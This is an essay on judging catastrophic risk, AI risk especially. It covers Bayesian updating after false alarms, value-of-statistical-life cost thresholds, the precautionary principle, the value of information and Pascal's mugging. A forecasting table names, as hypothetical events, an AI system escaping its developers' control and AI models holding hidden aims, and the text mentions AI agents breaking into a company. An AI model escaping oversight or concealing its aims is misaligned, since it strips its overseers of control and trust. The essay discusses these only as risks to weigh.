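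The higher the risk Penny predicted, the faster people should stop trusting her if democracy survives. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that she is right to put the risk at 90% per term, and otherwise thinks the risk is practically zero. His estimate starts at 45% and should fall to 0.09% after three terms in which democracy survives. If Penny had said 2%, his estimate should barely change after three such terms.

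Some of Alexander's readers objected that he had assumed the point in dispute, since everybody agrees that a large enough dose of any drug is toxic but people disagree about whether a capable enough AI will be catastrophic. The objection seems right about extinction. Alexander, however, claims only that it would be surprising if AI *never* became able to hack important systems or help terrorists, and AI agents have since broken into a real company. A technology can be certain to become dangerous in that sense without ever threatening everyone alive. The drug comparison therefore supports testing each new model, but gives much less support to any particular probability of human extinction.

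Another reader asked how many safe doses it would take before the doctor admitted that the drug was harmless. She can answer only if she said beforehand which doses she thought might be dangerous. A simpler case shows how this works. Somebody tosses a coin, and if it lands tails she hides a ball in one of 100 boxes, chosen at random. You open the boxes one at a time:

| Empty boxes opened | Chance that there is a ball in any remaining box | Chance that it is in the next box |
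|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 33% | 0.67% |
| 90 | 9% | 0.9% |

People who say "nothing happened last time" are right that each empty box makes it less likely that there is a ball at all, but people who urge caution are also right that the next box is more likely to hold it than the last one was. Once all 100 boxes have turned out to be empty, we know there is no ball. Someone who warns about AI but never says how many boxes there are can't be proved wrong, so she shouldn't get much credit if she turns out to be right.

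Steps that pass without trouble are also stronger evidence of safety when a real danger would have produced early warning signs. If the drug would make people sick at half the fatal dose, a patient who feels well after 500 milligrams has learned something useful about whether 750 would kill him, but he has learned very little if the drug kills without earlier symptoms.

This gives a fairer way to judge OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019. If the company thought misuse was probable, its later failure to find strong evidence of misuse counts heavily against its judgment. If it thought there was a 10% chance, the same result has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 and is only weak evidence against its judgment. The sceptic should find out how likely the company thought misuse was before she counts the case as a false alarm.

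### Writing the list in advance

*Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives Spee's experience as the reason that scientists write down their predictions before an experiment. The sceptic can do this too. She lists a few events that may happen in the next five years, estimates how likely each is if the danger is real and if it isn't, and works out where each result would leave her. Here is how it might look for someone who starts at 1%:

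| Event in the next five years | Chance if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Credence if it happens | Credence if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system escapes its developers' control for more than a month | 50% | 10% | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| Researchers find a reliable way to detect hidden aims in AI models | 20% | 50% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Progress in AI stalls for several years | 10% | 30% | 0.3% | 1.3% |

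The probabilities are invented, and other people would choose different ones. But anyone who fills in the two middle columns honestly will satisfy the averaging rule, because if an event would raise her credence, its failure to happen must lower it at least slightly. She will also notice, before the news arrives, if she can't think of anything that would raise her credence or anything that would lower it.

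It is less clear how often she should expect her belief to change. In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa calculates that a credence that starts at 50% and moves one percentage point at a time will take about 2,500 steps, on average, to reach 0% or 100%. If the evidence arrived evenly over ten years, that would mean nearly five steps a week. A critic replied that if the only evidence is whether the disaster has happened yet, someone at 50% will drift down by about a tenth of a point each week and make at most one large jump. Kwa and the critic came to agree that skilled forecasters make many small changes, but that nobody should force herself to make one every week or dwell on individual news stories.

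The sceptic has less reason than most to follow the news closely. If her belief starts at 1% and moves one point at a time, with up and down equally likely, it will take 99 moves on average to reach 0% or 100%, and half the time the first move will take it to zero. Rereading her list of events once or twice a year is probably enough. If two of them have happened by then, she should apply both likelihood ratios in full only if the events are independent. A stall in progress, for instance, would give researchers more time to find hidden aims, so those two events would not be independent. If she decides that one of her original probabilities was silly, she should correct it and note why.

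## How likely must a disaster be before precautions are worth their cost?

Once the sceptic has a rough estimate, she still has to decide what to do about it. A precaution is worth taking if:

reduction in probability × size of the loss > cost of the precaution

Whether a precaution is worth its cost depends on how much it lowers the probability of the disaster, not on how high that probability is. An expensive programme that leaves a 10% chance of disaster at 10% wastes money, while a cheap one that halves a 1 in 1,000 chance may be well worth its cost.

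The philosopher John Broome uses the example of a fire extinguisher. A house probably won't catch fire, but a fire would be so bad that even a small chance of one may justify the price of an extinguisher. An unlikely event can therefore matter more to a decision than the likely ones, though it doesn't always. In *A Small Chance of Disaster*, Broome (2013) expects the likely course of climate change to kill tens of millions of people. If there is also a 1 in 100 chance of a collapse that kills billions, the expected toll of the collapse is tens of millions too. If we count only deaths, the possible collapse then matters about as much as the likely damage.

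### How much agencies will pay to save a life

Suppose a government can spend $10 billion on a programme that lowers the chance of a disaster by 1 in 10,000, and the disaster would kill a billion people. The programme saves 100,000 lives on average, at $100,000 each. If it lowers the chance by only 1 in a million, it saves 1,000 lives on average, at $10 million each.

American agencies compare figures like these with the "value of a statistical life", which they estimate from what people will pay to reduce small risks. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* gives an example. If 100,000 people would each pay $50 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death.

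The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) values a statistical life at $14.1 million for 2026, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million (Kearsley, 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). The Department of Transportation uses almost the same figure, $14.2 million, in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it has since updated. The programme that costs $100,000 per life is well worth its cost even at the lowest of these figures. The one that costs $10 million per life is worth its cost at the HHS central figure but not at the lowest.

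If a sceptic puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000, a $10 billion programme that removes a tenth of the danger lowers that chance by 1 in 10,000. She can therefore support the programme even though she thinks the disaster very unlikely. If she puts the chance at 1 in 100,000, the programme lowers it by 1 in a million, and the decision is close.

The agencies' figures reflect American incomes. HHS assumes that the value per life rises in proportion to earnings, so the same method would give about $1.4 million in a country where people earn a tenth as much. The lower figure reflects what people can afford to pay, not what their lives are worth, but it matters for a programme that would protect the whole world. At $1.4 million per life, the cheaper programme is still easily worth its cost, but the more expensive one is not.

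Not every agency is willing to make this calculation. In a January 2026 rule on air pollution from gas turbines, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). The EPA thought the old figures suggested more certainty than it had. It had valued a life at about $11.7 million, according to Lubin's *Trump team accused of lowering the value of a human life*, and critics said the new value was zero. The agency replied that leaving out a dollar figure didn't mean ignoring people's health.

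Under the cost rule, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a billion deaths is just as bad as a million certain deaths. Some philosophers think we should give the worst outcomes extra weight, even when we know the probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that this is a better basis for precaution than a dislike of unknown probabilities. Anyone who gives the worst outcomes this extra weight will pay more to prevent a catastrophe than they would under the cost rule.

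For an unprecedented disaster, the hardest number to estimate may be how much a precaution would reduce the risk. A specialist who can defend an estimate of a 5% chance of catastrophe from AI may have no idea whether a given law would lower that chance to 4% or not change it at all. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restrictions on AI would probably increase the risk. If they are right, restrictions would be a bad way to reduce it even if they cost nothing.

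### Big bang, low bar

Price suggested the slogan "big bang, low bar" for the principle that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it needs to be for us to take it seriously. He hoped the slogan would become as familiar as "correlation is not causation".

The cost rule supports him, because if the loss is ten times as large, a precaution with the same cost and effect is worth taking at a tenth of the probability. But the probability required also depends on what the precaution costs and how well it works, which the slogan leaves out. The table shows three possible responses to a technology that might kill a billion people, using the HHS figure of $14.1 million per life. The costs and effects are invented.

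| Response | Cost | Share of the danger it removes | Worth it if the disaster is at least this likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | $10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Safety tests | $10 billion | 1 in 10 | 1 in 140,000 |
| Halting the technology | $10 trillion | 1 in 2 | 1 in 700 |

A sceptic who puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 should support the research and the tests but not the halt, while someone who puts it at 1% should support all three. If we value each life at only $1.4 million, the probability needed to justify each measure is ten times higher. The sceptic's answers stay the same, but the person at 1% should no longer support the halt, which now requires a risk of about 1 in 70. Whether the risk is "high enough to act on" therefore depends on the action being considered.

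Price suggests the serious accident rate of commercial flights as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from AI that could wipe out humanity. There are about 100,000 commercial flights a day and, he assumes, about three serious accidents a year, which is roughly one accident per 10 million flights.

The sceptic's estimate of 1 in 1,000 is 10,000 times this figure, so even by her estimate the risk deserves attention. But the figure may be impossible to meet as a limit on what to permit. A safety argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed can bring someone's estimate of the risk below 1 in 10 million only if their estimate without the argument was already below 1 in 10,000. The comparison also leaves out benefits. People accept the risk of flying because they want to get somewhere, and how much risk to accept from AI depends partly on what they expect to gain from it.

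### Who has to prove what

Price draws on Heather Douglas's comparison of emergency rooms and criminal courts to argue that people who want to set a catastrophic risk aside need a much stronger case than people who want to take it seriously. He reasons that wrongly ignoring such a risk would do far more harm than wrongly worrying about it. He says anyone who calls this unfair hasn't understood risk management.

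Hospitals and courts can use such different standards because they weigh their mistakes differently. If missing a heart attack is 100 times as bad as keeping a healthy patient in for tests, doctors should keep in anyone whose chance of having one is above about 1%. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only when it is more than about 91% sure.

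Precautions against a disaster can resemble either case. Testing a new AI model is like keeping a patient in overnight, since some time and money are lost if the precaution was unnecessary. Banning a technology for decades is more like a prison sentence, because it takes away people's freedom and may leave them much worse off if the danger was never real. Price's asymmetry is convincing for the tests. For the ban, Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably ask for proof from whoever wants to restrict people, although a large enough danger could still justify it.

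Price mainly criticises the 2023 *Nature* editorial, which dismissed "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk. He argues that leading researchers are on both sides, and that *Nature* can't have had the expertise to rule out the danger with the certainty that such large stakes require. He calls its attitude "little short of reckless", though he doesn't claim that the worried scientists are right.

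This is a strong criticism if the editors meant that the risk was too small to matter. But their headline was about what people should talk about, and talking about a risk is worthwhile only if it helps to reduce it. An editor could accept a 5% chance of catastrophe and still think that more articles would not reduce it, though that claim would need evidence too.

### Large stakes are not evidence

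The Earth's population of eight billion affects how much we should spend on looking for asteroids, but not how likely one is to hit us.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the German philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a "heuristic of fear", which gives pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones. John Harris and Søren Holm objected that people who systematically discount the evidence on one side will form a distorted picture of the world and may therefore do more harm than good.

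People who raise their probability estimate because a disaster would be severe count its severity twice, since multiplying the probability by the number of deaths already accounts for it. Suppose a sceptic believes the chance is 1 in 1,000 but says 1% to be on the safe side. If the disaster would kill a billion people, she gets an expected loss of 10 million lives, when her own belief implies one million.

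Toxicologists have a more honest way of being careful. They usually set the limit for people's exposure to a chemical by dividing the dose that is acceptable for animals by 100. They don't have to believe that people are 100 times as sensitive as rats. The margin is a visible part of the decision, so regulators can shrink it when better evidence arrives.

A claim about a worse disaster can be less probable, since a disaster is less likely to kill everyone than to kill at least a million people. The expected loss may therefore go up or down as the claimed death toll rises.

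### Precautions have victims too

The 1976 swine flu vaccine gave some people a rare nerve disease, and the epidemic it was meant to prevent never came. Precautions can also bring back a danger that people had under control. For example, nitrites in cured meat were suspected of causing cancer, but they prevent botulism, a deadly form of food poisoning that could return if they were removed.

The people a precaution harms are often hard to identify, especially when it delays something useful. Suppose pausing a new technology for a year would lower the chance of a billion deaths by 1 in 10,000, which saves 100,000 lives on average. If the technology would have saved 200,000 lives that year through better medicine, the pause would cause more deaths than it prevents. If the pause would lower the chance by 1 in 1,000 instead, it would save a million lives on average and clearly be worth it. Anyone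 who proposes or opposes a pause is relying on some estimate of how much it would lower the risk and how many lives would be lost to the delay.

Money and attention are limited too. A programme that saves lives for $100,000 each passes any agency's test, but if another could save them for $50,000 each, the government should fund that one first. Price recommends that people working on the immediate risks of AI collaborate with those working on the long-term risks, to avoid wasteful specialisation, but somebody would still have to divide the money between the two kinds of risk.

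False alarms can also reduce trust, a harm that the person giving the warning may overlook. Suppose a false alarm makes people 5 percentage points less likely to follow official advice in the next epidemic, and that advice would prevent 50,000 deaths if everybody followed it. The false alarm would then lead to about 2,500 more deaths if that epidemic comes. Nobody knows whether 5 points is realistic, and ignoring a real danger can also destroy trust.

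All of these are costs, so they belong on the right-hand side of the rule. They raise how likely a disaster must be before a precaution is worthwhile, for some precautions by a lot, but they don't show that precautions are generally a mistake.

### The precautionary principle

Governments have tried to put "better safe than sorry" into law as the precautionary principle. In its weak form, a lack of certainty is no excuse for doing nothing. The Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference, applies this to threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage and calls only for cost-effective measures. In the principle's strong form, a possible harm is itself a reason to act. The Wingspread statement, written in 1998 by about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists, says people should take precautions even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and that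 whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof.

Cass Sunstein argues in *Precautions & nature* that no reasonable person could object to the weak form of the precautionary principle, but that the strong form is incoherent. If a government must prevent every possible harm, it must ban a new pesticide that might cause cancer. But the ban might reduce harvests and leave people hungry, so the same rule forbids the ban. Since every option carries some risk, the principle forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. Sunstein thinks people don't notice this because they look at only some of the risks.

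Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that Sunstein is attacking a version hardly anyone holds. The economist Alan Randall points out that Sunstein's argument works only if any risk triggers the principle and the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. Most versions mention serious harm, and the risks are often unequal. This answers the charge of incoherence, but only by letting people compare the two sets of risks, which is similar to applying the cost rule.

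Sunstein has also called the weak form trivial, because he thinks everybody already follows it. The philosopher Daniel Steel disagrees, and history seems to support him. Opponents of regulation have often objected that nobody had proved harm beyond doubt, even when there was good evidence of it.

Steel also looked at supposed cases of excessive precaution. In many of them governments had never regulated anything, and most of the others involved mild, easily reversed measures, such as a warning label on saccharin. He concludes that governments tend to act too late and need a principle to correct this. That may well be true of pollution and chemicals, the subject of most of his evidence. The evidence is weaker support for drastic measures, since the precautions he found to be harmless were mostly small.

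The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has proposed a more limited principle. It uses a rule called maximin, which tells people to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied everywhere, maximin is absurdly timid. It prefers an option that pays either 7 or 6 to one that pays either 15 or 5, even if the 15 is almost certain. Gardiner would use it only when four conditions hold:

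- nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably
- people care little about what they might gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees
- the other options could have unacceptable results
- the possible outcomes are realistic

Home insurance roughly meets the three conditions, since most homeowners don't know the chance of a fire, won't much miss the premium, and couldn't bear to lose the house. AI meets them less well. Its critics and defenders agree that the probabilities are unreliable, but many people care a great deal about what AI might do for medicine or their incomes, so the second condition, that people won't much miss what they give up, is in doubt.

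The sceptic will probably dispute the fourth. Jeroen Hopster observes that scholars who disagree about almost everything else in this debate agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility, not a far-fetched fantasy. The sceptic therefore can't use the principle to avoid judging how likely the disaster is. To apply it, she must first judge the disaster realistic, which already means giving it more than a negligible probability.

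Even people who agree to be cautious may disagree about which choice is the cautious one. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save it but would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Some scientists think the treatment will save the lake, others that the lake will recover by itself, and others that it will die anyway. Hansson scores the death of the lake as a loss of 12 and the harm to the animals as a loss of 5:

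| | The treatment works | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the lake | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, the choice is to do nothing, because its worst result is −12, compared with −17 for treatment. Another cautious rule, minimax regret, is to compare how much worse each option could turn out than the other, and choose the one with the smaller maximum difference. Treatment could be 5 points worse than doing nothing, but doing nothing could be 7 points worse than treatment, so under this rule the choice is treatment.

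To apply the cost rule, we also need to know the chance that the treatment works. Treatment is worthwhile if that chance multiplied by 12 is more than 5, which means a chance above about 42%. People who can't say whether the chance is nearer 20% or 70% may prefer a cautious rule, but the two cautious rules give opposite answers. *There is no core to precaution* argues against Gardiner that no single formula can capture what it is to be careful, and that the varied practices people use in navigation capture it better.

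### Finding out first

The sceptic doesn't have to choose immediately between doing nothing and doing something drastic. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion, and a precaution certain to prevent it costs $100 billion. She gives the disaster a 1 in 1,000 chance, so the expected loss is $10 billion and the precaution isn't worth its cost.

Now suppose a study has a 90% chance of giving an alarming result if the danger is real and a 5% chance if it isn't. An alarming result would raise her credence to about 1.8% and the expected loss to about $177 billion, so she should then pay for the precaution. If she commissions the study and follows its result, she reduces her expected loss by $9 billion and spends an average of about $5 billion on the precaution. So the study is worth almost $4 billion to her, even though the precaution is not yet worth buying.

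The study is valuable only because its result could change what she does. If she initially put the probability of disaster at 1 in 100,000, even an alarming result would leave the expected loss at under $2 billion, and she would still refuse to spend $100 billion on precautions. In that case, she should not pay for the study, or should look for a more reliable one. Research can also be dangerous, for example when it shows people how to make a pathogen.

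The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 why people who expect to learn more should prefer choices they can undo. Cutting down a rainforest can't be undone, so waiting a year keeps both options open. Keeping the choice open is valuable even to someone who isn't averse to risk. This favours temporary limits over permanent ones, and stockpiles over mass treatment. The adviser who wanted to make the swine flu vaccine but store it therefore had a good idea, provided that officials could have distributed it fast enough.

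Some precautions are worth taking even if you think the disaster is very unlikely, because they have other benefits. Better computer security protects hospitals from ordinary criminals as well as from AI, and a policy that cuts greenhouse gases may also clean the local air. A sceptic and a worried specialist can both support these precautions without agreeing on how likely the disaster is.

But waiting can close off choices. Carbon dioxide that people emit while they study the climate stays in the atmosphere for a century or more. Price quotes Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who point out that early decisions about a technology can tightly limit later ones. In *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, Carter and Peterson say the core of the precautionary idea is that it is sometimes right to act instead of waiting for more information.

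In the same example, someone whose credence is 2% faces an expected loss of $200 billion, so he should buy the $100 billion precaution if he has to decide today. If the study took no time and cost $1 billion, he would do much better to get its result first, because his total expected cost would fall to about $28 billion. Most of that is the expected loss from the study missing a real danger.

If the study takes several years, the disaster may strike before it is finished. He should still wait if a real danger has a 10% chance of striking in that time, because his expected cost rises only to about $46 billion. If that chance is above about 40%, he should buy the precaution now, however good the study will eventually be. The same applies if the disaster would come later but the last chance to prevent it would pass during the study.

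## What if the probability is tiny and the stakes are vast?

If people decide by multiplying the probability of a loss by its size, anyone can sway them by inventing a larger loss. Yudkowsky named this problem in *Pascal's Mugging*, a 2007 blog post. In his example, a stranger asks you for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people if you refuse. He is almost certainly lying. But however small a probability you give his threat, he can name so many victims that the expected loss is much worse than losing five dollars.

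*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back ten times as much the next day. Pascal puts the chance of that at about 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises his offer to 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal replies that this makes the promise harder to believe, because he doubts the man has 20,000 livres.

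The mugger then claims to have magic powers. Pascal assigns a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion (1 in 10¹⁶) that the man has them and would use them to keep any promise he made. Knowing this, the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The contents of the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal and the promise is worth 100 such days on average, so he hands the wallet over.

The name refers to Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth believing in God. The mugger promises only finite rewards, so Pascal can't refuse the offer by objecting to infinite ones.

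A warning that a new technology might kill everyone can feel like Pascal's mugging, because the person giving it admits that the disaster is unlikely and then points out how many people it would kill. Price replies that for AI the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". The median AI researcher gave at least 5% to an outcome as bad as extinction, and even the superforecasters' 0.38% is trillions of times larger than Pascal's figure. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a 2015 post, had already objected to people using the label "Pascal's mugging" for any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes.

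Lewis (2023), in "Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian", has heard sceptics say that they put a risk at only 1 in 1,000, so working on it would mean falling for Pascal's Wager. Lewis thinks this inference is a mistake. A risk of 1 in 1,000 is a hundred times less pressing than a risk of 1 in 10, but people routinely insure against much smaller risks.

Price's reply is about the probability of the disaster, though, not how much anyone can lower it. Someone who puts the risk of disaster from AI at 5% may still think her own donation has less than a 1 in a billion chance of preventing it. The mugging objection can therefore still apply when one person decides what to do.

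### A theory that is probably false

In 2025 the philosophers Richard Yetter-Chappell and David Thorstad debated how much a small probability of enormous stakes can justify. Thorstad is a critic of longtermism, the view that improving the distant future should be one of our main priorities. He thinks the case for it depends on the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk of extinction is high now but will soon fall sharply and stay low.

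If the risk of extinction is 20% in this century and every later one, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries on average. Eliminating this century's risk would raise that average to five, a gain of one century. If humanity would instead last five million centuries once it got through this one, eliminating the same 20% risk would gain a million centuries on average.

Thorstad had written in a paper that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. In the essay "Rule high stakes in, not out", Chappell replied that this doesn't settle the question. If the constant-risk theory has a 99% chance of being right and the time of perils hypothesis has a 1% chance, the expected gain is:

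99% × 1 + 1% × 1,000,000 ≈ 10,001 centuries

Almost all of this total comes from the theory that is probably false, much as the chance of a flawed argument accounted for most of the risk in the example from Ord and colleagues. To reduce the total to about two centuries, a critic would have to show that the time of perils hypothesis has only a 1 in a million chance of being true.

Thorstad's *The nontrivial probability gambit* (2025) objects that people can make the same argument with any story. He invents a future in which a dictator called Carol tortures every living being for a very long time. If we also give Carol's future a 1% chance, and suppose that surviving this century would be as bad in that future as it would be good under the time of perils hypothesis, the expected values of the two possibilities cancel out. Somebody could then invent a benevolent dictator called Darryl, and so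 on. The only way to stop is to argue about which of these futures is more likely.

He adds that most such futures must have tiny probabilities. The probabilities of futures that can't happen together can't add up to more than 100%, so at most a hundred of them can have a 1% chance each, and people can invent far more than a hundred. Thorstad would readily give less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ to a future in which everyone has to listen to endless Christmas carols. The time of perils hypothesis is more plausible than that, but the versions that imply enormous stakes combine several bold claims. They require the risk to be perhaps 10% to 20% this century, to fall within a few centuries to a ten-thousandth of that or less, and to stay there for a million or a billion years. He thinks anyone who gives this combination a 1% chance needs evidence to justify it.

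Thorstad also warns that each appeal to a 1% chance shrinks the expected gain. Suppose a critic raises three independent objections to a project that would gain a million centuries, and a longtermist answers each by saying that the objection still has a 1% chance of being wrong. The expected gain then falls to one century. When the stakes are larger, the expected gain stays large after more of these replies. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives a 0.01% chance to a future with 10⁵² happy people, and calculates that lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 10²⁰ would create 10²⁸ lives on average. Fourteen such replies would reduce that to a single life, but Thorstad disputes the calculation's starting figures.

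Chappell answered in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He said the 1% was an illustration, and his essay had allowed for cases in which an equally credible theory points the other way. He didn't think Carol or the carols were remotely as credible as the time of perils. He objected to the step from "probably false" to "not important", and to Thorstad's paper calling the arguments for the hypothesis inconclusive without arguing that the hypothesis had a negligible probability. Thorstad replied that academic readers already know that uncertainty matters, and that he hadn't given a probability because he didn't think his arguments supported a particular one.

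Thorstad and Chappell seem to agree about the arithmetic. In the example, a 1% chance of the time of perils would make the expected gain enormous, but a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance wouldn't. They disagree about the prior. Thorstad finds the hypothesis implausible before hearing any argument for it, while Chappell finds some of Thorstad's own assumptions implausible, such as an apparent confidence that people won't settle other star systems within two thousand years. They also disagree about who has to provide the arguments. Thorstad thinks a bold claim about the distant future should have a tiny probability until somebody shows otherwise. Chappell thinks neither side can treat its own prior as the default, and whoever wants to change the other's mind has to offer a reason.

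Chappell is right that "probably false" is not enough to dismiss an idea, and Thorstad is right that not every serious-sounding idea deserves a probability of at least 1%. Another participant in the discussion offered the kind of argument Thorstad had asked for. People want to survive and will probably keep trying to make the world safer, whereas nobody is working towards compulsory carols. That is a reason to think a lasting fall in risk is much more likely than an arbitrary story, but it doesn't show whether the probability of such a fall is 1% or 1 in 100,000.

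### Larger promises, lower credence

When the mugger raised his offer to 20,000 livres, Bostrom's Pascal sensibly believed him less. If Pascal's credence falls at least as fast as the promise grows, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 100 livres is worth a tenth of a livre on average, and so is a 1 in 200,000 chance of 20,000. Pascal went wrong later, when he agreed to a single probability that the mugger would keep his promise, whatever it turned out to be.

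Pascal could justify a lower credence for larger sums because few people have 20,000 livres, but that limit wouldn't apply to someone with magic powers. The encyclopedia article *Pascal's mugging* quotes a 2007 comment by the economist Robin Hanson on Yudkowsky's post. Hanson discussed lower probabilities for cases in which many people get hurt. One way to defend the idea is to suppose that the lives of N people depend on a decision by one of them. If each is equally likely to be that person, your chance of being the one who decides is 1 in N, which cancels out the number of lives at stake.

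This wouldn't stop anyone from believing in a real danger. An astronomer might start with a prior of 1 in 8 billion that everyone alive depends on her next report. But accurate measurements of an asteroid's orbit can have a likelihood ratio much larger than 8 billion, while the mugger offers only his word. The same reasoning would make it very hard to believe that 10⁵⁰ future people depend on what we do this century.

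Yudkowsky worried about reasoners, including future AI systems, that base their priors on simplicity. One standard method halves a hypothesis's prior for every extra binary digit needed to describe it. But some short descriptions refer to gigantic numbers. In a notation invented by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, 3↑↑3 means 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. With one more arrow, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers of three with 7,625,597,484,987 levels. The mugger in Yudkowsky's post threatens 3↑↑↑↑3 people. Another arrow adds only a few binary digits to the description, so it might divide the prior by 100, but it increases the number of victims by more than anyone could write out in full.

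Yudkowsky considered giving a lower prior probability to any hypothesis that takes a lot of computation to simulate. He saw that this would also favour the theory that the galaxies are little lights on a painted backdrop.

Some readers argued that the mugger might be just as likely to kill people if you did pay him, so the two possibilities cancel out. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Someone else pointed out that a man who starts a conversation with an outrageous lie to get money is not typical. The problem for Yudkowsky is that the two possibilities would have to cancel *exactly*, because the number of lives at stake would magnify even a tiny difference between them. He had no solution, but he would rather doubt his grasp of rationality than pay.

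### Ignoring probabilities below a cutoff

Another way out is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714, according to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*. People who like the idea have disagreed about where to put the cutoff:

| Proposed by | Ignore probabilities below |
|---|---|
| Comte de Buffon, naturalist | 1 in 10,000 |
| Marquis de Condorcet, mathematician | About 1 in 100,000 |
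| Émile Borel, mathematician | 1 in a million |
| Bradley Monton, philosopher | 1 in 2 quadrillion |

Buffon's figure is roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 will die within a day, a risk he thought such men ignored. Thorstad gives the other three cutoffs, though he mistakenly describes Monton as a defender of fanaticism. The highest cutoff is 200 billion times the lowest. All four fall between Pascal's 1 in 10 quadrillion and the sceptic's 1 in 1,000.

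The main problem with a cutoff is that people can divide one risk into many small ones. Lewis roughly estimates that someone in Britain who crosses a road without looking has an 8 in a million chance of serious injury. Under Buffon's or Condorcet's cutoff, she can ignore that. But if she does this once a day for fifty years, her chance of serious injury is about 14%. Similarly, EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* points out that a 1 in 100 risk per century is only about 1 in 5 billion per minute.

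Lewis suggests that a risk is large enough to count if at least one reasonable way of grouping it brings it to 1 in a million. This accounts for the road example, because it is natural to evaluate a habit of not looking as a whole. But almost any risk reaches 1 in a million if we add it up over enough people and centuries, so somebody still has to judge which groupings are reasonable.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists further problems with a cutoff. Below it, people become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. An engineer who ignored every risk below 1 in a million would have no reason to reduce a dam's risk of bursting from 1 in 2 million to 1 in 2 billion, even if it cost nothing. She would also have no reason to care whether the dam was above a field or a city.

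A more careful version, called tail discounting, ranks a gamble's possible results from best to worst and ignores only the extremes at each end, except to break ties. A long list of slightly different results no longer causes trouble, because the rule depends on the chance of getting a given result *or better*. But saving one life with a probability just above the cutoff still counts for more than saving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the cutoff either permits gambles much like the ones it was meant to rule out or leads people to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

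### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the difficulty isn't limited to cutoffs. On your deathbed, God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. Then he offers 100 years, with the probability again reduced by a thousandth of its value. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and barely changes your chances:

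| Trades accepted | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | About 1 in 5 billion trillion |

Every trade seems like an improvement, but someone who accepts all of them has exchanged a certain year for almost certain death that day. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of such choices must have one of three unattractive features:

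- Recklessness: for any certain good and any probability, however tiny, some finite prize is large enough that a gamble on it is better than the certain good.
- Timidity: at some point, no prize, however large, can make up for a slight fall in the probability of winning.
- Intransitivity: a person can prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

The last of these is awkward in practice, because a person who prefers each ticket to the one before, but the first ticket to the last, would pay the devil to swap the last ticket for the first and could then repeat the whole series of trades.

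Using a cutoff is a form of timidity, and it doesn't prevent long-shot gambles. Someone who otherwise maximises expected years of life but uses Buffon's cutoff would accept the first 9,205 trades and refuse the next one. By then she would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving the night. A higher cutoff, such as 10%, would avoid that, but she would then also ignore many risks that everyone insures against.

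A person can also be timid because she thinks there is a limit to how good things can get, so extra happy years eventually add almost nothing. This view would stop the mugger, since beyond some point promising her more would make almost no difference. But suppose ten billion happy years would bring her very close to the limit, and she is offered a coin toss that gives her ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. She would have to refuse an increase to 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads if it meant a second hour of misery on tails.

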